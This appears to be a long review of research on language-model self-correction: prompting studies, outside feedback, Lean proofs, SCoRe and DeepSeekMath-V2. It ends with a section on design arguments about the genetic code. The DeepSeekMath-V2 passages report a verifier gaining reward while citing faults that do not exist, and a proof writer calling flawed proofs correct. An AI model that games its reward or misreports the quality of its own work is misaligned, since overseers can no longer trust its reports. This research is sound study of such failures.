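Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA to the wrong options, which often look relevant, so that asking the model to review its answer nudges it towards one of them. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions each from CommonSenseQA and GSM8K, so its fall from 82% to 80% on CommonSenseQA is a difference of four questions, and its fall on GSM8K is a difference of 13.

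A weak first prompt can also make revision look good. In one of *Self-Refine*'s writing tasks, the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues reran the task, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Their remaining objection was that the studies often compared revision, which takes several calls to a model, with a method that takes fewer. They proposed a vote among the same number of independent answers as the fairer comparison.

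Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no study in which models successfully corrected their answers on general tasks using feedback they had generated through prompting alone. Revision worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on a few tasks exceptionally well suited to self-correction without outside feedback.

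### Larger tests, mixed results

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets, in a benchmark they call CorrectBench. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. One of the methods, Chain-of-Verification, has the model write and answer questions that check its draft. Another, Reflexion, has it write feedback to itself before it tries again. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, for methods that use no outside help:

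| Questions | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | *Self-Refine* | Chain-of-Verification | Reflexion without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 78.5 | 63.9 |
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 69.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 18.6 | 16.5 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 19.3 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 67.6 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 61.2 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 48.3 |
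| MATH (harder mathematics) | 75.1 | 72.6 | 81.8 | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7 | 60.1 | not tested | 77.0 | not tested |

The gains on GPQA are the most impressive but also the most doubtful. Models scored 18.6% with the plain prompt, well below the 25% they would get by guessing among the four options. The plain prompt probably failed to produce usable answers, a problem that a second attempt could fix. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning helped as much as *Self-Refine* did. The gains on AQUA and MATH are harder to dismiss, because step-by-step reasoning didn't help there.

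Tie and colleagues also sorted answers from different models into right and wrong ones, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise them with Chain-of-Verification. It corrected 31.6% of the wrong answers on GPQA, 36.0% on AQUA and 52.1% on HotpotQA, and changed between 6.7% and 8.1% of the right answers to wrong ones. They consider this a good result, but the net gain depends on a model's initial accuracy. Claude's own initial accuracy was 32% on GPQA, 81% on AQUA and 88% on HotpotQA. At the measured rates, revision would add about 19 points on GPQA and almost nothing on the other two.

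DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, was about as accurate after revision as before on most datasets. They suggest that it already checks its work as it answers. It also made few errors in its first answers, so there was little to correct.

The broadest of these studies, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K and two sets of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ's questions are about a passage of text, and Corr2Cause's are about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

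Two of Zhang's results show that the fix rate alone is a poor guide to whether revision improves accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ both fixed 35.0% of their errors. The 8B model also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it had started at only 17.4% and had many errors to fix. The 70B model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started at 89.3% and had few errors to fix.

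But many of the GSM8K scores in this study are suspiciously low. Qwen2.5 7B started at 21.7%, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 91.9% on the same dataset for a model of the same name and size. Zhang's procedures varied between models, and at least one run limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut some answers short. The large gains on GSM8K may therefore reflect poor first attempts more than the models' ability to correct reasoning.

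Zhang also tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and pushing models harder to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a classifier to predict whether revision was worth trying, based on the first answer and signs such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on Corr2Cause, selective revision left accuracy at 56.1%, while revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that the classifier's test questions were separate from its training data. Training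 the classifier also requires questions with known answers.

### Why checkable answers favour revision

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. At one extreme are SAT puzzles, the family of true-or-false puzzles that includes the 3-SAT ones Saunders and colleagues used. At the other are multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The fix and harm rates below follow from the changes that Stav and colleagues report. All figures are percentages:

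| Model | SAT accuracy, before → after | SAT fix rate | SAT harm rate | Exam accuracy, before → after | Exam fix rate | Exam harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 50 | 6 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 10 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 74 | 0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 12 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 68 | 1 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 17 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 58 | 1 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 19 | 52 |
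| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 100 | 0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 16 | 27 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but for different reasons. On SAT, the model has a reason to keep a solution that meets every condition in the list, and when a solution is wrong, the condition it fails shows where to start the repair. Harm rates were low enough that revision helped even Gemini Pro, which started at 97%.

An expert question offers no such test, so the model can only form a second opinion with the same knowledge that produced the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 17 of its 22 right answers on the exam but still raised its score, because it had 178 wrong answers to change. When so few answers start out right, even a fresh guess can raise the score. The harm rates on the exam are imprecise because four of the models started with only 19 to 33 right answers.

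Stav and colleagues found the same tendency within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 of the tasks on how easy the answers are to verify and how much reasoning the task needs. Tasks with more verifiable answers gained more from revision (correlation 0.65), and so did tasks that need more reasoning (0.54). Scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on word sorting but fell by 4.3 on film recommendation. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic puzzles that the two models rated as heavy on reasoning but not especially easy to verify. Ease of checking is therefore not the only factor, since a second attempt also gives the model more room to reason.

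The prompts may account for some of these gains. For the collection's open-ended questions, the first prompt included an instruction to be a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt included one to go straight to the reasoning and the final answer. For SAT, only the revision prompt included an instruction to check the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues kept new facts about the task out of the revision prompts, but a better procedure can help as much as a new fact. The comparison would have been fairer if the first prompt had included instructions to reason and check before answering.

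In word games, where several moves can be reasonable, models sometimes changed their answers just for the sake of change. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889, while the other four models' scores rose.

### Asking again and taking a vote

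An alternative to revision, called self-consistency, is to have the model answer the same question several times from scratch and take the most common answer. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, a majority of three attempts will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of nine about 73%, even if all the wrong attempts agree. If they disagree, the right answer can win without a majority. But if the model tends to make the same mistake on a question, voting makes that mistake more likely to win.

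Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a GSM8K problem, read one another's answers and revise their own. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. One round of debate, which took six responses, reached 83.2%, while a vote among six reached 85.3%. Two rounds, which took nine responses, reached 83.0%, while a vote among nine reached 88.2%. They conclude that debate helps by bringing several answers into agreement, as a vote does, and that the critiques add nothing. In their other test, having a single copy revise its own answer took five calls to the model and slightly lowered accuracy.

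In voting, each attempt starts fresh, whereas a model that revises has its first answer in view and may repeat the mistake in it. But voting works only if the software can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options but hard for essays or proofs. A SAT puzzle can also have several valid solutions, which would split the vote between right answers. On such tasks, checking a solution makes more sense than counting how often it appears.

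Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting, and Tie and colleagues compared revision only with single answers. Their results therefore do not show whether the models benefited from examining their answers or just from more computation.

### Restating the problem instead of criticising the answer

Wan and colleagues suspect that critiques fail because they lead to superficial fixes to an answer based on a misunderstanding of the task. Their method, Self-Thought, replaces the critique with a description of the problem. Given the question and its first answer, the model writes a template that lists the variables, the constraints and the general type of problem. It then solves the problem again using the template.

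Four larger models were tested on word sorting, mate-in-one chess puzzles, two years of the AIME mathematics competition, and the Game of 24, where players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. One round of revision raised average accuracy from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini, from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o, from 73% to 78% for o3-mini, and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. In the same tests, *Self-Refine* raised GPT-4o's average by two points and lowered the averages of the other three models.

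The largest difference was on the Game of 24. GPT-4o-mini's initial accuracy was 38.8%. Self-Thought raised it to 87.8% by correcting 83% of the wrong answers while making 5% of the right ones wrong. *Self-Refine* corrected 18% of the wrong answers but made 63% of the right ones wrong, which lowered accuracy to 25.5%. The results for the competition are much less certain because each year has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

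On the competition problems, Wan and colleagues tried putting the instructions for writing a template in the first prompt and asking for the answer directly. Accuracy was clearly lower than with the full method. It was also lower when the model wrote a summary of the problem instead of a template, even though this took about as many calls, so the extra computation doesn't seem to explain the whole gain.

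The paper also reports that Self-Thought matches or beats voting for o3-mini, but the comparison favours Self-Thought. Voting gets one answer for each round of Self-Thought, and each round takes two calls, one for the template and one for the new solution. Five rounds therefore take about twice as many calls as a vote among five answers.

Distil-Thought, a variant for weaker models, uses a template from GPT-4o-mini. It raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 28% to 62%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 11% to 28%. Wan and colleagues drew the template from cases in which GPT-4o-mini had corrected its answer, and they needed the right answers to identify those cases. The gains therefore don't show that the weaker models can correct themselves.

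## What do outside feedback and training add to self-correction?

An outside check can catch a mistake that a model would overlook again when rereading its own work. Suppose a model writes a program to find the largest number in a list. The program starts its record of the largest number so far at 0, so for a list containing only −3 and −7 it returns 0 instead of −3. The model didn't account for negative numbers, but anyone who runs the program on that list will see the wrong result.

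Outside feedback provides a check whose errors don't depend on the model's. It can also protect right answers, if the model revises only programs that fail a test and every correct program passes. But a program may pass all the tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried, and a model that writes its own tests may leave out negative numbers for the same reason it forgot them in the program.

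Users can provide outside feedback too. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to improve responses that contained planted faults. A large model fixed the fault 86.3% of the time without feedback and 95.6% with it, while a small model improved from 42.7% to 77.9%.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

A formal proof covers every case to which its theorem applies, while program tests cover only selected cases. People or models can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and software then checks that each step follows from the ones before. A model checking its own proof may accept an invalid step because it has a mistaken belief about algebra, but the software will still reject that step.

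Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In August, OpenAI had released complete Lean proofs for all ten problems in a smaller collection (Quartz, 2026).

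OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the October release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. Human checking of the rest will be slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a formal proof.

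A written proof may be wrong even when the Lean proof generated from it passes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the true theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their deliberately faulty proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0, instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem but not the argument they had asked the model to translate.

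Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so the Lean result is weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem holds may therefore be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

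### When the feedback is right and the answer stays wrong

A model also has to use the feedback it receives. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine sets of questions with definite answers. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained what was wrong. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds. The rounds ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so feedback could never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

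Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared it with the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percentage points below that ceiling, or about five to seven of the 30 problems. On GPQA's science questions, they fell 3 to 8 points short.

When the only feedback was that the answer was wrong, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% on GPQA after ten rounds. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that crossed out each rejected option would reach 100% by its fourth attempt without knowing any science. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options even after learning that those options were wrong. With explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, Maverick reached 96.5%.

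OpenAI's o4-mini classified the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved, as a check on whether poor feedback was to blame. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, depending on the dataset and the version of Claude. Human annotators reviewed a sample of its classifications and agreed with 96% of them. The 100% figures include those for AIME, where only a few problems can have remained unsolved.

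Making the answers more varied helped only a little. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the ceiling. Resistance to feedback showed no link to a model's confidence, the number of steps in a problem or how familiar its subject was. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so unusually hard questions alone can't explain the resistance.

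GPT-4.1 mini's feedback could still be vague or mistaken. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed that possibility by using a program to check simple rules. A model might have to write a paragraph of an exact length that contains certain words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, such as a missing word or the number of words to add. The model had eight revisions to satisfy all the rules at once. The study covered 19 models, with 480 tasks of each of three kinds. This table gives the final success rates for six of the models:

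| Model | Exact length | Required words and positions | Number of sentences, with other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |

Models differ in how well they revise even when they start from the same drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both revised Qwen's drafts, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%, even though Llama is the smaller model. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when given feedback to remove ten words or add as many as 20.

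In 84.8% of failures on exact length, the model produced at least one draft identical to an earlier one. When runs began to repeat, the researchers removed the earlier conversation and kept only the current draft and its feedback. This made GLM-4 9B 49.2 percentage points more likely to avoid repeating itself in its next draft, but raised its final success rate by only 5 points, to 8.3%.

These tasks test whether a model can carry out an exact instruction, not whether it understands a flaw in an argument. The problem also isn't universal, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 averaged 99.0%. *Feedback Friction* is closer to ordinary reasoning, but its models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use explanations better.

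### Why imitating corrections is not enough

Outside feedback can also teach a model during training, so that it corrects itself later without help. The obvious method is to collect examples in which a wrong answer becomes a right one and train the model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH problems. In one version, they kept the model's own successful corrections. In another, they paired its wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The fix and harm rates here follow from the changes they report:

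| Training examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Paired wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Paired answers and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

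Most of the improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers it corrected barely rose, and in the last version it stopped correcting anything. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". The model learns to give a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no changes, which is a safe way to imitate the examples.

The examples also go out of date, because they contain mistakes the model made before training, and the trained model makes different ones. As training continued, the model became better at correcting the old mistakes and worse at correcting its own new ones.

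SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own answers. The model answers a problem, receives a general instruction to correct any error, and answers again. A program scores its answers against the correct one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the model keeps producing new attempts during training, it practises on its current mistakes.

SCoRe has two training stages. The first stage improves the model's second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first answer and repeating it. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a reward for improvement from the first attempt to the second.

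Suppose a right answer earns 1 point on each attempt, and the second attempt gains an extra point for correcting a wrong answer and loses a point for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The second attempt then earns 2 points for a correction, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −1 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. With these numbers, a model can't earn more by deliberately failing first and then correcting itself, because being right twice also earns 2 points in total.

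Training with SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 percentage points. The original model lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, so revision added about 4.4 points after training. This result is still important because the model received no outside feedback when it was tested. Kumar and colleagues also report that, with a fixed number of samples, using some for revision became more effective than using all of them for independent attempts, which partly answers the objection that revision merely uses more computation.

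### Does rewarding right answers teach a model to check itself?

SCoRe gives a model a separate turn to correct itself, while reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 (2025) often reconsider a step within a single chain of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a base model. It rewarded correct final answers and the use of a required format, but gave the model no examples of self-checking. During training, R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer, and it reconsidered earlier steps more often.

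Training that rewards only the final answer can encourage a model to recheck its work. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times, and the attempts in which it rechecks a sum are right more often than the others. Training raises the probability of everything in the successful attempts, including the rechecking. But it can reward only what the model already writes at least occasionally. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the base model already showed such self-reflection. If so, training mainly made an existing habit more common, although it may also have taught the model when to use it.

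More rechecking doesn't necessarily mean more correction. A model may write "wait" and then repeat its first answer, and Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 could often stop early on easy questions with little loss of accuracy. Rewarding final answers also gives full credit to a right answer reached by a mistake. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often approve proofs with obvious flaws. A problem that asks for a proof may also have no final answer to compare.

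### A proof writer, its checker and a check on the checker

DeepSeek's remedy was to train a model to grade proofs. Its researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its score *s*. If it predicted *s*′, its reward was

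*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

The verifier can earn this reward in full even when its report identifies the wrong error. If a proof deserves 0 because of a faulty inequality, for example, the verifier can predict 0 and cite an error that doesn't exist. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so that reports with invented faults receive a lower reward. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though these ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in training. The verifier's accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same.

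The researchers then trained a model to write proofs. When they had asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed this by rewarding both parts:

*R* = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (*R*<sub>score</sub> × quality of the self-assessment)

The verifier scores the proof, and *R*<sub>score</sub> now measures how close the writer's own score comes to the verifier's. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0 if the writer calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the writer gives it 0 and correctly explains why. Admitting a fault therefore pays better than hiding it, and repairing it first pays better still. (The full formula also requires the response to follow a set format.)

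As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. To label them, the researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used repeated meta-verification to check whether the faults it reported were real. This works because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements in their quality checks.

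The final model can both write and check proofs. In one test, it revised each proof until it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts, and average quality rose substantially with more attempts. The trained verifier measured this improvement, so the test wouldn't reveal errors that the writer and verifier both miss.

Human experts graded the proofs in a more demanding test. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof.

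These scores show that trained self-checking can work on problems far harder than those in early self-correction studies. But they don't separate the effect of checking from the effect of making so many attempts. The model's standard of correctness also came from outside, because human experts supplied the first scores.

DeepSeekMath-V2 assesses a proof after writing it. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues instead train a single model to critique each reasoning step before writing the next, and they reward the reasoning and the critiques separately. This could let the model catch an error before building on it.

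### Repairing an answer without identifying the fault

Training a model to correct its answers doesn't necessarily teach it to explain its errors. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a model is told that *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 and must find the remainder for (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6). Its first solution correctly reduces the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but then gives the remainder as 1 instead of 3.

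On its second attempt, the model replaced the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder when divided by 7, and got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24. This leaves the correct remainder, 3. But the revised solution doesn't mention the mistake about 192, so a reader who compared the two versions might conclude that using 8 was wrong, although it wasn't. SCoRe rewards the model for reaching the right answer, whether or not it identifies the error.

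DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards its verifier for describing faults accurately, and the verifier's reports improved even though its scores did not. Identifying a fault therefore seems to need its own training, separate from recognising that a proof is bad. Even with that training, the verifier describes only the written proof. A model could correctly state that 192 leaves a remainder of 3 and still be unable to say why it had written 1.

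## Does code-like information require a language-using designer?

DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from human experts what counts as a correct proof. A living cell also follows rules it can break. Its genes specify the sequence of amino acids in a protein, and the cell sometimes inserts the wrong one. No person wrote those rules, but several writers argue that only a mind that already uses symbols can set up a code, so some mind must have written them.

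### How the genetic code works

DNA is a long molecule built from four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T. To make a protein, the cell copies a gene into messenger RNA, a related molecule with U in place of T, and reads the copy in groups of three bases called codons. Of the 64 codons, 61 each specify one of 20 amino acids and three mark the end of the protein. CUU, for example, specifies leucine.

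The codon and the amino acid never touch, but are connected by an adaptor molecule called transfer RNA, as Meyer and Nelson (2011) describe in *Can the Origin of the Genetic Code Be Explained by Direct RNA Templating?*. Three bases near one end of the transfer RNA pair with the codon, and the other end, about 7 nanometres away, carries the amino acid. Every amino acid attaches to the same three bases, CCA, so those bases can't select the right one. Enzymes called synthetases select it instead. Most cells have 20 of these enzymes, and each recognises one amino acid and joins it to the matching transfer RNAs. If an enzyme joined a different amino acid to the transfer RNA for CUU, then CUU would specify that amino acid instead.

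The link between codon and amino acid therefore looks like a convention. It also raises a puzzle, because the synthetases that implement the code are themselves proteins, which the cell builds using that code.

### Four arguments for a designer

The chemist Charles Thaxton compares DNA with writing. Thaxton (1986), in *DNA, Design, and the Origin of Life*, begins with two kinds of order. A snowflake's pattern follows from the way water molecules bond, and it repeats, like a book that contains only the sentence "I love you" over and over. The faces on Mount Rushmore cut across hard and soft rock alike, so erosion can't explain them. Thaxton groups DNA with the carved faces and with written messages, because its bases follow no repeating pattern and yet their exact order matters. He calls this property specified complexity. His argument runs:

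1. DNA and written messages both have specified complexity.
2. Wherever people have observed the source of such a sequence, it was an intelligent one.
3. Similar effects have similar causes.
4. So an intelligent source probably produced the first DNA.

This argument from analogy is only as strong as the resemblance between DNA and writing. Thaxton doesn't claim to identify the source, which he thinks could lie within the universe or beyond it.

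The German engineer Werner Gitt argues that (1) information is, by definition, a coded message that conveys an intended purpose, (2) only a sender with a mind can intend a purpose, and (3) DNA contains information in this sense. The argument is deductive, so if these premises are true, DNA certainly had a sender. But anyone who doubts that DNA had a sender will also doubt that it conveys an intended purpose, and a definition can't show that it does. Gitt's *In The Beginning Was Information* offers his account of information as the basis for a model that would refute evolution.

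Perry Marshall, an electrical engineer and business consultant, argues by induction that DNA was designed. In the version reprinted by Atheist Nutters (2015), he says that the pattern in DNA is by definition a code, and that observation shows all codes of known origin to be designed. He then argues by elimination that DNA came from God. Necrofiles' *aliens created our dna. or not* (2008) lists the sources he considers as humans, aliens, chance, an undiscovered law of nature, and a superintelligence that he calls God. In *Language, Information, and the Origin of DNA*, Marshall (2012) concedes that aliens are possible but objects that they only push the question back in time. He rejects chance because it isn't a repeatable process, and an undiscovered law because nobody can test one until someone observes a code arising naturally.

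Stephen Meyer, a philosopher of science at the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, presents the most developed argument in his book *Signature in the Cell* (2009). Meyer (2011), in *Of Molecules and (Straw) Men*, summarises it as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning by which a geologist attributes a layer of ash to a volcano instead of an earthquake. Its steps are:

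1. The best explanation of a past event is a cause that we know can produce such an effect.
2. We know of no undirected physical or chemical process that can produce the information needed for the first life.
3. We know that intelligent agents can produce information of this kind.
4. So intelligent design is the best explanation of that information.

Meyer offers his argument as an explanation, so a critic could defeat it with a better one. It concerns only the origin of the first life. For the sake of argument, he accepts that mutation and natural selection can add information to organisms that already exist.

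### What kind of information?

In Claude Shannon's theory, a message carries more information the less probable it is. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. If all 64 codons are equally likely, each one carries log<sub>2</sub> 64, or 6 bits, and a string of ten carries 60 bits whether it comes from a working gene or a random process. Meyer makes the same point by comparing the opening words of the Gettysburg Address with a string of nonsense letters of the same length. Both carry the same amount of Shannon information if every letter is equally likely.

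Functional information measures how rare it is for a sequence to do a particular job. If *M* of *N* possible sequences do it, then

functional information = −log<sub>2</sub>(*M* ÷ *N*)

Six of the 64 codons specify leucine, so specifying leucine takes −log<sub>2</sub>(6 ÷ 64), or about 3.4 bits. Only one codon specifies methionine, so specifying methionine takes all 6 bits.

Neither formula measures meaning. The sentence "Apples are sweet" is about apples and would be false if apples were sour, but nothing in either formula represents what a sentence is about or whether it is true.

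Thaxton's argument moves between these senses. He quotes the biophysicist Hubert Yockey, who wrote that the mathematical treatment of genes and written language is identical. That is true of Shannon's measure, but the measure applies equally well to nonsense, so the shared mathematics isn't evidence of a shared cause. Thaxton also needs to claim that DNA's order matters, which is a claim about function. He then describes DNA as a message and a communication, as if a sequence with a function must also have a meaning.

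Marshall's definition changes too. In replies to sceptics that Scibaithak (2010) reposted, he defines coded information as a system of symbols that an encoder and decoder use to transmit a message independent of the medium. A few paragraphs later, he requires the message to represent "an idea or plan". If a code must represent someone's idea, it needs a mind by definition, and we don't need to observe other codes to conclude that. Marshall also cites a formal definition that Yockey uses, in which a code is a unique mapping from the letters of one alphabet to the letters of another. The genetic code fits this definition well, but it doesn't mention ideas or minds.

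The apologetics organisation Reasons to Believe makes a similar shift while trying to avoid one. A sceptic had pointed out that tree rings and volcanic rocks carry information without a mind. Reasons to Believe's *Does Information Come from a Mind?* answers that semantic information, which communicates meaning through symbols, differs from the algorithmic information behind tree rings, which amounts to a set of instructions such as the laws of nature. The distinction is fair and would let the argument set tree rings aside. But the article ends by attributing the information in genes, rock piles and tree rings to a mind, and so treats the sceptic's counterexample as evidence for the claim it was meant to test.

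Meyer argues more carefully, setting Shannon's measure aside and relying only on function. However, his examples of information that people have traced to a mind include radio signals and carved monuments, which work by conveying meaning to a reader. Since DNA works without a reader who understands it, these examples are less similar to it than the word "information" suggests.

Philosophers and biologists haven't agreed on which sense of "information" suits genes. A US National Academies report treats it as an open question whether one consistent measure could cover everything from DNA to bee dances. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on replication, quoted in a discussion below Evolving Thoughts' *Genes* (2014), favours some form of semantic information but adds that no account of it is widely accepted. The entry compares the sense of "information" in molecular biology's central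 dogma, which holds that information can't flow from protein to DNA, to the fit of a template.

### Do genes refer to anything?

The philosopher John Wilkins, who writes Evolving Thoughts, objects that genes don't refer as words do. People can use the word "dog" to talk about a dog that isn't there, whereas DNA takes part in the chemical process that produces a protein. Wilkins considers whether a gene might resemble a sentence that brings about what it describes, as when a police officer says "You are under arrest". But such sentences are a small part of language, and they work only because people understand them.

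TalkOrigins' *Claim CB180* (2005) compares the genetic code to a cipher, with a single arbitrary step that converts codons into amino acids. Physics then determines how the chain of amino acids folds, and the resulting shape determines what the protein does. In Thaxton's own example, the letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German because the two languages have different conventions. Once a cell has made a protein, no such convention determines what the protein does.

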